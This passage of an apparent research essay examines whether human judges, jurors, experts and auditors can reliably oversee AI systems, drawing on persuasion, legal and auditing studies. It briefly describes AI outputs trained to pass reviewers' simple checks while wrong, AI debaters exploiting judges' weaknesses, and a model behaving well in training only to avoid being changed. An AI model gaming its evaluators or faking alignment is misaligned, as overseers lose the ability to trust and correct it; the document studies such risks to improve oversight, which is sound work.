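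Trust in the AI adviser also seemed to start high and fall with evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI adviser in their first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser.

Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the right answer helped an AI adviser only when the participant already had a firm opinion. The estimated advantage over arguing for the wrong answer was about 1 percentage point when the participant was 50% confident and about 17 points when the participant was 90% confident. Advisers that used flattery in their opening message also tended to be more successful, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

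The participants were not paid for being right, and more might have resisted if they had been. Even so, AI oversight resembles the condition without feedback, because judges are needed most on questions to which nobody has the answer. Organisers could mix in questions with known answers and promptly tell the judges how the system did on them. Four such questions were enough to change people's behaviour in these experiments. But a system may be reliable only on questions that people can check, and a good record on those would then make judges trust it too much on the rest.

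### Knowing the subject

Jones and colleagues also asked participants how much they knew about physics, logic and probability. Those who rated their expertise in a field higher answered its questions more accurately before talking to the adviser, so the ratings reflected some real knowledge. But they were not significantly harder to persuade (p = 0.40). Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade. A one-standard-deviation increase in this trait was associated with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the adviser's success rate.

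Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the study compares students who know some physics with students who know none, and is weak evidence about physicists. It does suggest that knowledge helps when it is enough to answer the question. Among people who began with the right answer, the adviser was likely to persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. A specialist knows more of the answers, so should more often be both right and confident. On questions the specialist can't answer, general familiarity with the field may give no protection. Confidence alone is a poor guide to whether someone is right, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

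In other experiments, too, modest amounts of knowledge gave at most partial protection. In the detective debates, judges who knew about the technique in use were just as likely to side with the debater using it, and neither experience of debates nor familiarity with detective stories consistently protected them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

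The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment are closer to the specialists an oversight scheme would hire. Their skill didn't prevent the rise in accepted errors, partly because they checked code by running a few simple tests and looking for common mistakes, and the training had produced programs that passed these checks. Experts who all learned the same checks could share this weakness. However, Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' ability, so more experienced programmers with more time might have caught the errors.

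### Court judges inside and outside the law

The best evidence that expertise protects people comes from the law. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan and colleagues (2016) tested whether political values would sway how people interpreted the law. They gave two invented cases to 253 American state court judges, 800 members of the public, and groups of lawyers and law students.

In one case, the defendants had left 400 large, reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and the question was whether this broke a law against depositing "junk" or "debris". Half of the participants read that the defendants were helping migrants to cross the border illegally, and the other half read that they were building a fence to keep migrants out. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre and claimed not to know that this was illegal.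 Some participants read that the centre gave out free information on birth control and abortion services, and others that it counselled women on alternatives to abortion. What the containers were for and what the centre did were irrelevant to the legal questions.

The public's answers varied with their values. For example, Kahan and colleagues report that one group, whose values tend to go with support for abortion rights, found against the officer 52% of the time when the leak had helped the centre that gave information on abortion services, and 60% when it had helped the centre that counselled women on alternatives. The court judges' and lawyers' answers showed no such pattern, but the law students were almost as biased as the public.

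The participants also rated a series of risks, including global warming and the legalisation of marijuana. Kahan and colleagues found that the court judges, who had set their values aside when reading a statute, were as divided along cultural lines over these risks as everyone else.

Kahan and colleagues had proposed this possibility, which they called domain-specific immunity. On this account, professional judgment depends largely on recognising patterns. A strong chess player sees at a glance which positions resemble ones that have led to wins, and a good doctor sees which diseases are worth testing for. Careful reasoning still matters because experts use it to review their successes and failures, which gradually corrects what they notice. Experienced lawyers have learned which features of a case matter, so they attend to the wording of the statute and not to the border fence. That training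 does not teach them what to look for in climate data.

General reasoning ability would not explain the result as well. Kahan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who were better at careful reasoning were more likely to reach conclusions that suited their group. The law students' results also fit this pattern, since they included students from Harvard and Yale who presumably reasoned well but had little experience. Jones and colleagues' finding about people who enjoy effortful thinking does not necessarily conflict with this, because their questions were about physics and probability, where few people have a side to defend. On a politically charged question, people might put the same effort into defending their own side.

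The experiment is limited evidence about AI oversight. It tested whether court judges could ignore their own values, and nobody tried to persuade them of a wrong answer. It used only two cases. The invitation described the study as being about legal reasoning among the public, students, lawyers and court judges, which may have put the court judges on their guard.

Court judges can still make other errors within their own field. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* cites research in which court judges showed anchoring, hindsight bias and mistakes in statistical reasoning. Anchoring could, for example, lead a court judge to award more in damages because the claimant demanded a huge sum. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was foreseeable once one knows that it happened, matters when a court judge has to decide whether someone took reasonable care.

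*Blinking on the Bench* (2007), by the legal scholars Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, documented how readily court judges rely on intuition. The scholars gave about 250 state court judges a three-question test in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. The court judges averaged 1.23 correct answers, as Kahan and colleagues report, compared with about 0.65 for the general public. So on average, court judges were better than the public at overruling a first impression, but they still failed to do so on more than half of the questions. Guthrie and colleagues recommended aids such as checklists, which make a court judge consider several factors in turn before deciding.

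These findings are compatible with the result on political values. Legal training teaches people to disregard who the parties are, and colleagues and higher courts would object to a ruling that didn't. But a court judge seldom finds out what the right award would have been, or how likely an accident was beforehand, so experience has less chance to correct errors in these judgments. If that explanation is right, years in a profession protect people only from the mistakes that the profession regularly detects.

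### How far the protection reaches

On this reading, the cardiologist in the arthritis example may well be able to ignore the maker's name when reading a trial report, because doctors train to look at how a trial was run. That training would not protect the cardiologist against a clever argument about statistics, and it would help even less in deciding whether the AI system making the argument deserves trust. The court judges' views on climate change are a reason not to assume that a distinguished specialist is a good judge in general.

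Much of AI oversight lacks the conditions that seem to have protected the court judges. Programmers find out whether their code runs, and doctors sometimes learn whether a diagnosis was right. But people who judge whether an advanced AI system is safe, or whether its research on a new problem is sound, have few past cases to draw on and may never learn which of their verdicts were wrong. Specialists know more about these subjects than laypeople, but organisers can't assume they are harder to fool. Organisers could test this by giving specialists persuasive wrong answers, some from their own field and some from just outside it, and counting how many they accept.

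## How well do jurors judge expert testimony?

Courts have long settled technical disputes by something like debate. When someone sues a chemical company over an illness, each side hires scientists to testify, lawyers question the other side's scientists, and a jury with no training in the subject decides whom to believe. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between two statements "founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Like lay judges of a debate, jurors need experts because they lack specialist knowledge, but they need some of that knowledge to tell which expert is right.

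Jurors usually reach the same verdict a court judge would have. But in experiments, they often miss serious flaws in scientific evidence, and hearing an opposing expert tends to make them distrust both experts, including the one who is right.

### Agreement with court judges

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American court judges how they would have decided the jury trials they were presiding over. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 criminal trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with just over 300 serious criminal trials held in four American courts in 2000 and 2001. The newer questionnaire asked court judges for their own verdict before the jury announced its decision. Both studies counted a hung jury, one that can't agree on a verdict, as half a conviction and half an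 acquittal.

| Outcome | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the court judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

In the newer study, agreement between court judges and juries ranged from 64% in Washington, DC to 89% in the Phoenix area. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Eisenberg and colleagues think this is because juries require more proof. They asked court judges to rate the evidence for conviction from 1 to 7. At a rating of 4, court judges would have convicted about 65% of defendants, while juries convicted about half. At 5, court judges would have convicted over 90%, and juries convicted nearly 80%. Kalven and Zeisel also believed that close cases free jurors to act on values the law leaves out. *Liberation Reconsidered*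 (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) examines this idea. Some disagreements therefore have little to do with how well jurors understood the evidence.

Agreement doesn't establish that either of them is right. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, points out that people who convict most defendants will often agree by chance. Without the hung juries, agreement in the newer data was 77%. A court judge and a jury who convicted at the same rates but picked the defendants at random would have agreed 62% of the time. A standard correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

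κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Spencer calculates 0.38 for the newer trials and 0.47 for Kalven and Zeisel's.

He also shows how to get from agreement to a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose the court judge and the jury are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

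a = p² + (1 − p)²

With a = 0.77, p is about 0.87 or 0.13, because two deciders who were each wrong 87% of the time would agree as often as two who were each right 87% of the time. So we can't tell from agreement alone whether the deciders were usually right or usually wrong.

Even if the higher solution is the right one, Spencer argues that 87% is probably too high. The court judge and the jury hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar may fool both. If hearing the same evidence adds 10 percentage points to their agreement, the same calculation gives an accuracy of only about 79%. His argument also assumes that court judges are on average at least as accurate as juries. A more detailed model suggests that judges are slightly more accurate, although juries convict fewer innocent people. By its estimates, juries in these trials convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted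 14% of those who were guilty. These figures are uncertain, and the four courts were not a representative sample.

Using agreement to pick judges for AI oversight raises the same problem. Khan and colleagues kept debate judges partly because they agreed with one another. This method should exclude careless people, but it could also favour judges who share a mistake.

### Credentials and complex testimony

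*Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) tested what jurors do when they can't follow an expert. In the study, 54 adults from the Princeton area watched a one-hour video of an invented trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company. The biochemist's testimony had four versions, which varied his credentials and his language. He had either degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles on cancer or a more modest career, and he gave the same evidence in either plain words or jargon. For example, he said that PCBs caused "hepatomegaly" in animals when using jargon, and liver disease when speaking plainly.

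The company's expert always had impressive credentials and always spoke in jargon. The mock jurors gave their verdicts individually, without discussing the case.

| The worker's expert | Impressive credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony | 91% found for the worker | 64% found for the worker |
| Plain testimony | 64% found for the worker | 83% found for the worker |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors rely on credentials when testimony is too complex to judge by its content. The groups had only 12 to 16 members, and the verdicts are weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. They report p = 0.001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.18 with groups of 12 and 16. The difference between 64% and 83% for plain testimony was not significant. The jurors' confidence ratings are better evidence for the conclusion. On a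 scale from −9 (certain the company was right) to 9 (certain the worker was right), the average after complex testimony was 6.5 for the distinguished expert and 1.3 for the modest one (p < 0.05).

The distinguished expert was also more convincing in jargon than in plain words, which counts against the hope that honest debaters can win by being clear. Remembering the testimony didn't solve the problem. The mock jurors answered about seven in ten factual questions correctly, with no detectable difference between the groups.

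Relying on credentials makes sense if better-qualified experts are more often right. But both sides in a lawsuit can usually find an expert with good credentials, and two copies of the same AI model have identical ones. When credentials don't distinguish the two sides, judges may turn to some other cue, such as the fluency or length of an argument.

Real jurors seem to pay more attention to content than this experiment suggests. Hans describes a study of fifty civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions, and only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. A third were about what had caused the injury or damage. Recordings of their deliberations showed jurors trying to work out whether the experts were right, and the jurors who understood the evidence best tended to be the most influential.

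The legal sociologist Richard Lempert examined thirteen long or technically difficult trials, including cases about groundwater pollution and junk bonds. He found eleven of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. In an asbestos case, jurors gave every plaintiff enough money for a severe illness because an expert had told them that the disease gets worse with time, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The honest debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment similarly lost many of their debates by leaving out important evidence.

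Lempert also describes a trade secrets trial in which the chemistry baffled the jurors, but nearly all of them leaned towards sensible verdicts because they didn't need to understand it fully. A jury can decide whether a company stole a formula without knowing how the formula works. Lay judges in AI oversight may need to understand more of the science, because they can't avoid it when deciding whether a piece of research is correct.

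### Sensitivity and general scepticism

An opposing expert might help jurors tell good evidence from bad, or might make them trust all of it less. Either way, they would reject more bad evidence, so an experiment that tests only bad evidence can't show which effect occurred.

Suppose a share s of all expert testimony is sound. If jurors accept a fraction g of the sound testimony and a fraction b of the unsound, the share they judge correctly is

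sg + (1 − s)(1 − b)

In this example, jurors who hear no opposing expert accept 80% of sound testimony and 60% of unsound testimony. General scepticism lowers both rates by 30 points, while greater sensitivity lowers only the rate for unsound testimony.

| Jurors' reaction | Sound testimony accepted | Unsound testimony accepted | Correct if 20% is sound | Correct if 50% is sound | Correct if 80% is sound |
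|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 80% | 60% | 48% | 60% | 72% |
| General scepticism | 50% | 30% | 66% | 60% | 54% |
| Greater sensitivity | 80% | 30% | 72% | 75% | 78% |

Greater sensitivity to the quality of testimony always helps, but general scepticism helps only when most testimony is unsound. When most of it is sound, scepticism makes jurors less accurate. Scepticism can still be worthwhile if accepting a bad claim does far more harm than rejecting a good one, as when the claim is that a powerful AI system is safe. But an organiser could produce the same scepticism without a debate by telling judges to demand more proof.

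The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera and her colleagues have spent some thirty years testing whether jurors notice flawed research. She reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. A typical experiment presents mock jurors with an expert whose study is either sound or has a particular flaw. The study might lack a control group, contain a confound (a difference between the groups besides the one under study), or have results that the experimenter's expectations could have influenced. In several experiments, jurors did not recognise these flaws.

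Missing control groups seem to be the easiest flaw to notice. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 adults read about a child sexual abuse case in which a defence expert described his own research on children's memory. They rated the research lower when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound or when the experimenter could have biased it. According to Kovera in *Expert Evidence*, people who enjoy effortful thinking are better at spotting a missing control group. Such people were also harder for an AI adviser to persuade in Jones and colleagues' experiments, so an organiser might look for this trait in judges, though it doesn't guarantee that they will notice subtler flaws.

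Cross-examination helps jurors account for some flaws in expert evidence. When a lawyer's questions pointed to a missing control group, mock jurors took it into account. Similar questioning did not help when the study had failed to measure what it claimed to measure, or when the expert had relied on an unreliable psychological test. Once someone has raised the question, a juror probably needs little training to see why researchers should compare a treated group with an untreated one, while explaining why a test is unreliable takes longer.

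The results for opposing experts are more discouraging. In an experiment by Levett and Kovera, which Hans describes, a defence expert presented either good or poor research, and some mock jurors then heard an expert for the prosecution. The second expert made them more sceptical of the first, even when the first expert's research was good. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, ran three further studies with different cases and again found general scepticism. In one later experiment, jurors became more sensitive to a study's quality when the opposing expert used a visual aid to take them through its flaws and show why they undermined its conclusion.

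Experiments since 2020 show that opposing experts can strongly influence jurors, but not always that jurors were right to be swayed. Hans reports a 2021 study by Mitchell and Garrett in which a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence, either by saying that the print was too poor to judge or by saying that it excluded the defendant. General testimony about methods and error rates had less effect. In a 2024 study, a defence expert who explained the limits of firearms examination also weakened the prosecution's case. An expert who can neutralise poor fingerprint evidence might also neutralise good evidence, and a study would need to include both to test this.

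Jurors may also notice a difference in the quality of testimony but not act on it. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports that people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently follow these ratings. Experimenters who only ask judges to rate the arguments could therefore overestimate how much a debate has helped.

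Rahman and colleagues' results on COVID-19 claims allow a rough test of whether debate produces sensitivity. Judges ended up agreeing with a lone adviser 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 63% when the adviser was wrong. In debates, they agreed with the right debater 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. Adding an opponent reduced agreement with the right side by 14 points and with the wrong side by 33. Some of that looks like general scepticism, but the gap between right and wrong grew from 21 points to 40, so judges were also more sensitive. More thoughtful judges were selected for the debates, which may explain part of the difference.

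General scepticism is harder to detect in a debate between two answers, because a judge who trusts neither debater still has to pick an answer. The judge will probably rely on a prior belief or guess. To detect this, experimenters could let judges say that neither side has convinced them.

### Do court judges evaluate science better?

Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, US federal judges have had to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Court suggested asking whether some possible result could prove the theory wrong, what the method's error rate is, whether other scientists have reviewed the research, and whether the field accepts it. The Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to counter any bad science that judges admitted.

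Few court judges understood all of these criteria. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state court judges. The great majority supported the role *Daubert* gave them, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rates. Court judges who don't understand error rates will find it hard to ask the right questions about a forensic test.

When Kovera and McAuliff gave court judges a description of an expert's planned testimony, flaws in the research did not affect whether the judges would admit it. The researchers gave the same materials to lawyers, and 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whatever its quality. The lawyers also questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Jurors learn nothing from objections that lawyers would make in any case. A debater rewarded only for winning has the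 same reason to object to everything, so a judge needs to assess the content of each objection and give no weight to the fact that it was made.

Court judges know more than jurors about some kinds of evidence. A survey by CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, found that court judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people and lawyers did. Court judges with more training reported excluding a larger share of evidence. The training may have taught them to recognise bad evidence, or it may only have made them stricter.

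Court judges' own views can also affect how they evaluate research. In a 1999 study that Hans cites, state court judges and law students gave higher ratings to research on the death penalty when its results matched their attitudes. Kahan and colleagues similarly found that court judges were neutral about statutes but not about questions of risk. Experience in weighing testimony doesn't seem to make people evaluate science impartially.

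### Special juries and complex cases

For many years, courts in England and the United States addressed jurors' lack of knowledge by routinely using special juries, also called "blue ribbon" juries, whose members they chose for their education, standing or experience in a trade. These juries fell out of use as lawmakers came to prefer a cross-section of the community, although American courts have never held them unconstitutional.

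The case for bringing back special juries is that educated jurors understand scientific evidence better. Hans accepts this but advises against them. Education doesn't remove bias, and people who know more science can be better at interpreting it to suit themselves. Expert jurors may also dominate the discussion, and a jury of similar people loses the benefits of diversity. In two mock-jury studies by Bergold and Kovera, members of diverse juries made more high-quality contributions. In another experiment, Hans and her colleagues had mock juries discuss conflicting testimony about DNA from hairs. The jurors with the least education understood the evidence worst at the start and gained the most from the discussion. Discussion in a mixed group can therefore provide some of the knowledge that selecting educated jurors would have, but only if someone in the group has it.

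Other critics would take the most difficult civil cases away from juries. The document examiner Albert Osborn, who otherwise defended juries, argued in 1937 that some technical cases should never go before untrained people. If court judges understand complex evidence and jurors do not, the two should disagree more often in complex trials. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign of this in criminal cases, and Hans cites two other studies with similar results. But court judges and juries would also agree if the same expert had misled both, so their agreement in complex trials is only moderate evidence that juries understand the evidence. It does suggest that moving these cases to court judges would change few verdicts. Few court judges have scientific training either. In one study, about 7% of federal court judges had majored in science or technology.

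Helping jurors during the trial may be more useful than replacing them. In the DNA experiment, mock jurors understood more when they had a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference, perhaps because the trial lasted only an hour. Jurors also need help with probabilities. Suppose 1% of people would match a DNA sample by chance, and 10,000 people besides the defendant could have left it. About 100 of them would match, so without any other evidence, the chance that a matching defendant left the sample is about 1 in 101. From the 1% figure, many jurors instead conclude that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. A table of the matching people makes the correct chance much easier to see than a percentage does.

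### Does questioning jurors remove the biased ones?

Before an American trial, the court judge or the lawyers question potential jurors in a procedure called voir dire. The court can remove people who seem biased, and each side can reject some without giving a reason. This is the closest courts come to screening judges for impartiality.

The right questions can reveal attitudes that bear on how well jurors understand scientific evidence. In the DNA experiment, mock jurors who worried about the dangers of science understood the evidence less well, while enthusiasm for science made no difference. However, lawyers don't always ask about such attitudes. In a trial over whether the weedkiller Roundup had caused a man's cancer, the questionnaire covered training in fields such as toxicology and statistics, but Hans notes that it had no question about trust in science.

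The fact that attitudes matter doesn't show that voir dire removes the people whose attitudes would distort the verdict. To test that, researchers would have to compare the verdicts of rejected and seated jurors in cases where the correct verdict is known. Each side's lawyers want jurors who will favour their client, not impartial ones. If both sides are equally good at selecting them, they may remove the people with the most extreme attitudes in either direction.

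Lawyers may also keep experts off the jury. Cooper and colleagues cite research in which jurors in long trials were less likely to have a college education or relevant knowledge, partly because lawyers had rejected people who knew the subject. A side with a weak technical case has good reason to reject such people. An AI developer with the right to veto auditors would have the same incentive, and could present each veto as a concern about bias.

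Screening for one kind of bias can also make a group worse at its task. In death penalty cases, American courts exclude people whose opposition to the penalty would prevent them from applying the law. In a 1984 mock-jury study, groups that included some opponents of the penalty remembered the evidence more accurately than groups made up only of people who had passed this test.

### One verdict or thousands

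A single AI debate closely resembles a trial: two sides with opposite aims select what a lay person hears, and that person has to choose between claims they can't check. Lay judges of an AI debate will probably miss some of the same flaws as jurors, and an opponent may make them more sceptical of every argument without making them better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. Unlike courts, which seldom find out whether a verdict was right, the organisers of an oversight scheme can test their judges on questions with known answers.

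The comparison breaks down when the verdicts are used for training. A jury decides one case and goes home. Lawyers and hired experts do learn what works on juries, but slowly. Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a rhetorical trick raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of trials needed with the trick, and again without it, is about

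n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, this comes to nearly 1,600 trials of each kind, more than most lawyers will ever see. A developer can collect that many verdicts quickly, especially if a reward model replaces the human judges. A weakness that changes one jury verdict in twenty could therefore shape what an AI debater says.

Courts also bring in new jurors for every trial, so no expert can study one jury for long. Changing judges in the same way would stop a debater from exploiting one person's habits, but it would not protect against a mistake that most people make, such as overlooking a confound, because most new judges would make it too.

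## Do experts and auditors stay neutral when one side picks or pays them?

In experiments, forensic experts and arbitrators leaned towards whichever side they thought had appointed them. Pollution auditors in India reported far more honestly once the plants they inspected stopped choosing and paying them, although the same reform also introduced checks on their work. In a trial, each side hires its own experts and can challenge the other side's, but an AI audit has no opposing side to challenge the auditor. The company under examination usually picks the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and has some control over what the public reads.

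### Scoring the same files for opposite sides

Adversarial allegiance, the drift of an expert's opinion towards the side that hired them, is hard to detect in real trials. Lawyers look for experts likely to support their case, so a prosecution expert with a harsh opinion may have held it all along. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie avoided this problem by recruiting more than 100 practising forensic experts with an offer of free training, then deceiving them about who they were working for.

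In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. Some believed they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. The four files came from real past cases, according to Big Think. The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments for assessing risk. One is a psychopathy checklist that leaves a good deal to the assessor's judgment, and the other adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions.

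Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, and the gap was wider on the psychopathy checklist. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the hiring side made no difference. Other gaps were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues conclude only that some experts showed allegiance. They had no neutral group for comparison, so either group could have shifted its scores, or both could have.

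The researchers paid both groups, so payment alone can't explain the gap. The experts also had no long relationship with a client to protect. Experts in actual cases often have one, and may hope for more work from the same lawyers, so allegiance could well be stronger outside the experiment.

Experts don't seem to notice the effect in themselves. The forensic psychologist Randy Otto said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that his colleagues see bias as a problem for other people and "truly believe" that the hiring side doesn't affect their own opinions. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, but this did not change their minds. Asking auditors to declare any bias is therefore unlikely to reveal a bias toward the side that hired them.

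### Being hired and being chosen

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) distinguishes several kinds of partisan expert: the hired gun, the expert who unconsciously tries to be a good member of the team, and the expert whose fringe views happen to suit the client. The last may be completely sincere, since the client found someone who already agreed.

An extension of the earlier bias-and-noise model separates these effects. Suppose honest experts' opinions on a question vary around the truth q with standard deviation σ. One side consults n of them, hires the one whose opinion suits it best, and the expert then drifts by an amount a out of allegiance. On average, the opinion the court hears is

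q + a + c_n σ

where c_n is how far the most favourable of n opinions lies from the average. If opinions follow a normal distribution, c_n is 0.56 for two experts, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. A side that consults three honest experts and hires the most favourable one therefore shifts the testimony by as much as the largest gap in Murrie and colleagues' experiment, without any expert changing their mind. If both sides do this, and each hired expert also drifts by half of that gap, the two will end up about 2.5 standard deviations apart.

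Murrie and colleagues assigned experts to sides themselves, so their result reflects allegiance and not the client's choice of expert. A real scheme has to deal with both. Hiding the client's identity from the expert can remove allegiance, but the client still chooses the expert. Random assignment prevents that, though experts who know which side they work for may still drift toward it.

In international arbitration, private arbitrators settle disputes such as those between foreign investors and governments. Each side often appoints one member of a three-person tribunal. For *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), Puig and Strezhnev ran survey experiments with arbitration professionals around the world. They told some, chosen at random, which party had appointed them, and didn't tell the others. The arbitrators tended to favour the party that had appointed them. In a post on the Kluwer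 Arbitration Blog (2016), Puig describes this as an implicit bias that can affect even arbitrators who are trying to stay neutral.

Puig acknowledges on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog that the experiment could not show how much such bias changes a tribunal's decisions. The effect may be small when the two appointees lean equally far in opposite directions, because their votes cancel out and the third arbitrator decides. When a court hears an expert from each side, their biases may also roughly offset each other. But when a company picks the only auditor, any bias towards the company stays in the result because no opposing appointee offsets it.

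### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors of industrial plants were chosen and paid.

From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollution and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

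The plants, the auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Proper measurements would have cost more than that for most plants, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

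All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment, and half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
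- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Towards the end of the second year, the same agency made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, which let Duflo and colleagues measure how honest ordinary auditors were. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

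Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, a fall of about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under one system with the same auditor's reports under the other. The same people told the truth more often when the plant no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work, so the new system had not simply replaced dishonest auditors with honest ones.

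A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that plants in the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. An honest report put them at the greatest risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

### Four changes in one package

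The experiment shows that the four changes worked together, but not which of them were necessary. Let A, C, R and P stand for random assignment, central payment, repeated readings and pay for accuracy, each equal to 1 if a plant's audit has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. If the effects simply add up, the rate of false reports is

F = f + αA + γC + ρR + πP

In the second year, all plants under the new system had all four features and the others had none. The difference between the groups therefore equals α + γ + ρ + π, and many combinations of the four numbers give the same total. Repeated readings might have produced the whole difference, or they might have mattered only because the plant could no longer dismiss an auditor who reported honestly.

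Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further. But by then auditors had also had a year to learn how the repeated readings worked, so the comparison between years is weaker evidence than the random assignment of plants.

The parts probably depend on one another. A plant that can't choose its auditor can't shop for a lenient one, but an unchecked auditor could still save money by not measuring anything. A higher fee gives the auditor more to lose only if someone might discover false reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Even a 20% chance that a reading will be measured again strongly deters an auditor who cheats often. If that chance is independent for each reading, an auditor who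 falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one measured again.

Researchers could have separated the effects by testing every combination of the four features, which would have meant 16 versions of the audit with about 30 plants in each. They could then have compared, for example, all the plants with random assignment against all those without it, though some interactions between features would have been hard to measure with so few plants in each version.

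Credit ratings provide some evidence on the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

An AI regulator couldn't copy the Gujarat system directly. An inspector can measure smoke from a chimney twice and compare the readings, but no instrument can measure the risk that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. There are also few qualified auditors, which limits how much random assignment can help.

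### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use the company's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

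Anthropic chose METR and grants it access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. Its money comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. If METR lost Anthropic's goodwill, it would therefore lose access but not its income.

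Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of a model can go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. It also wants them to be independent, with no equity in the company they evaluate and no financial or operational dependence on it. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a professional services firm. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

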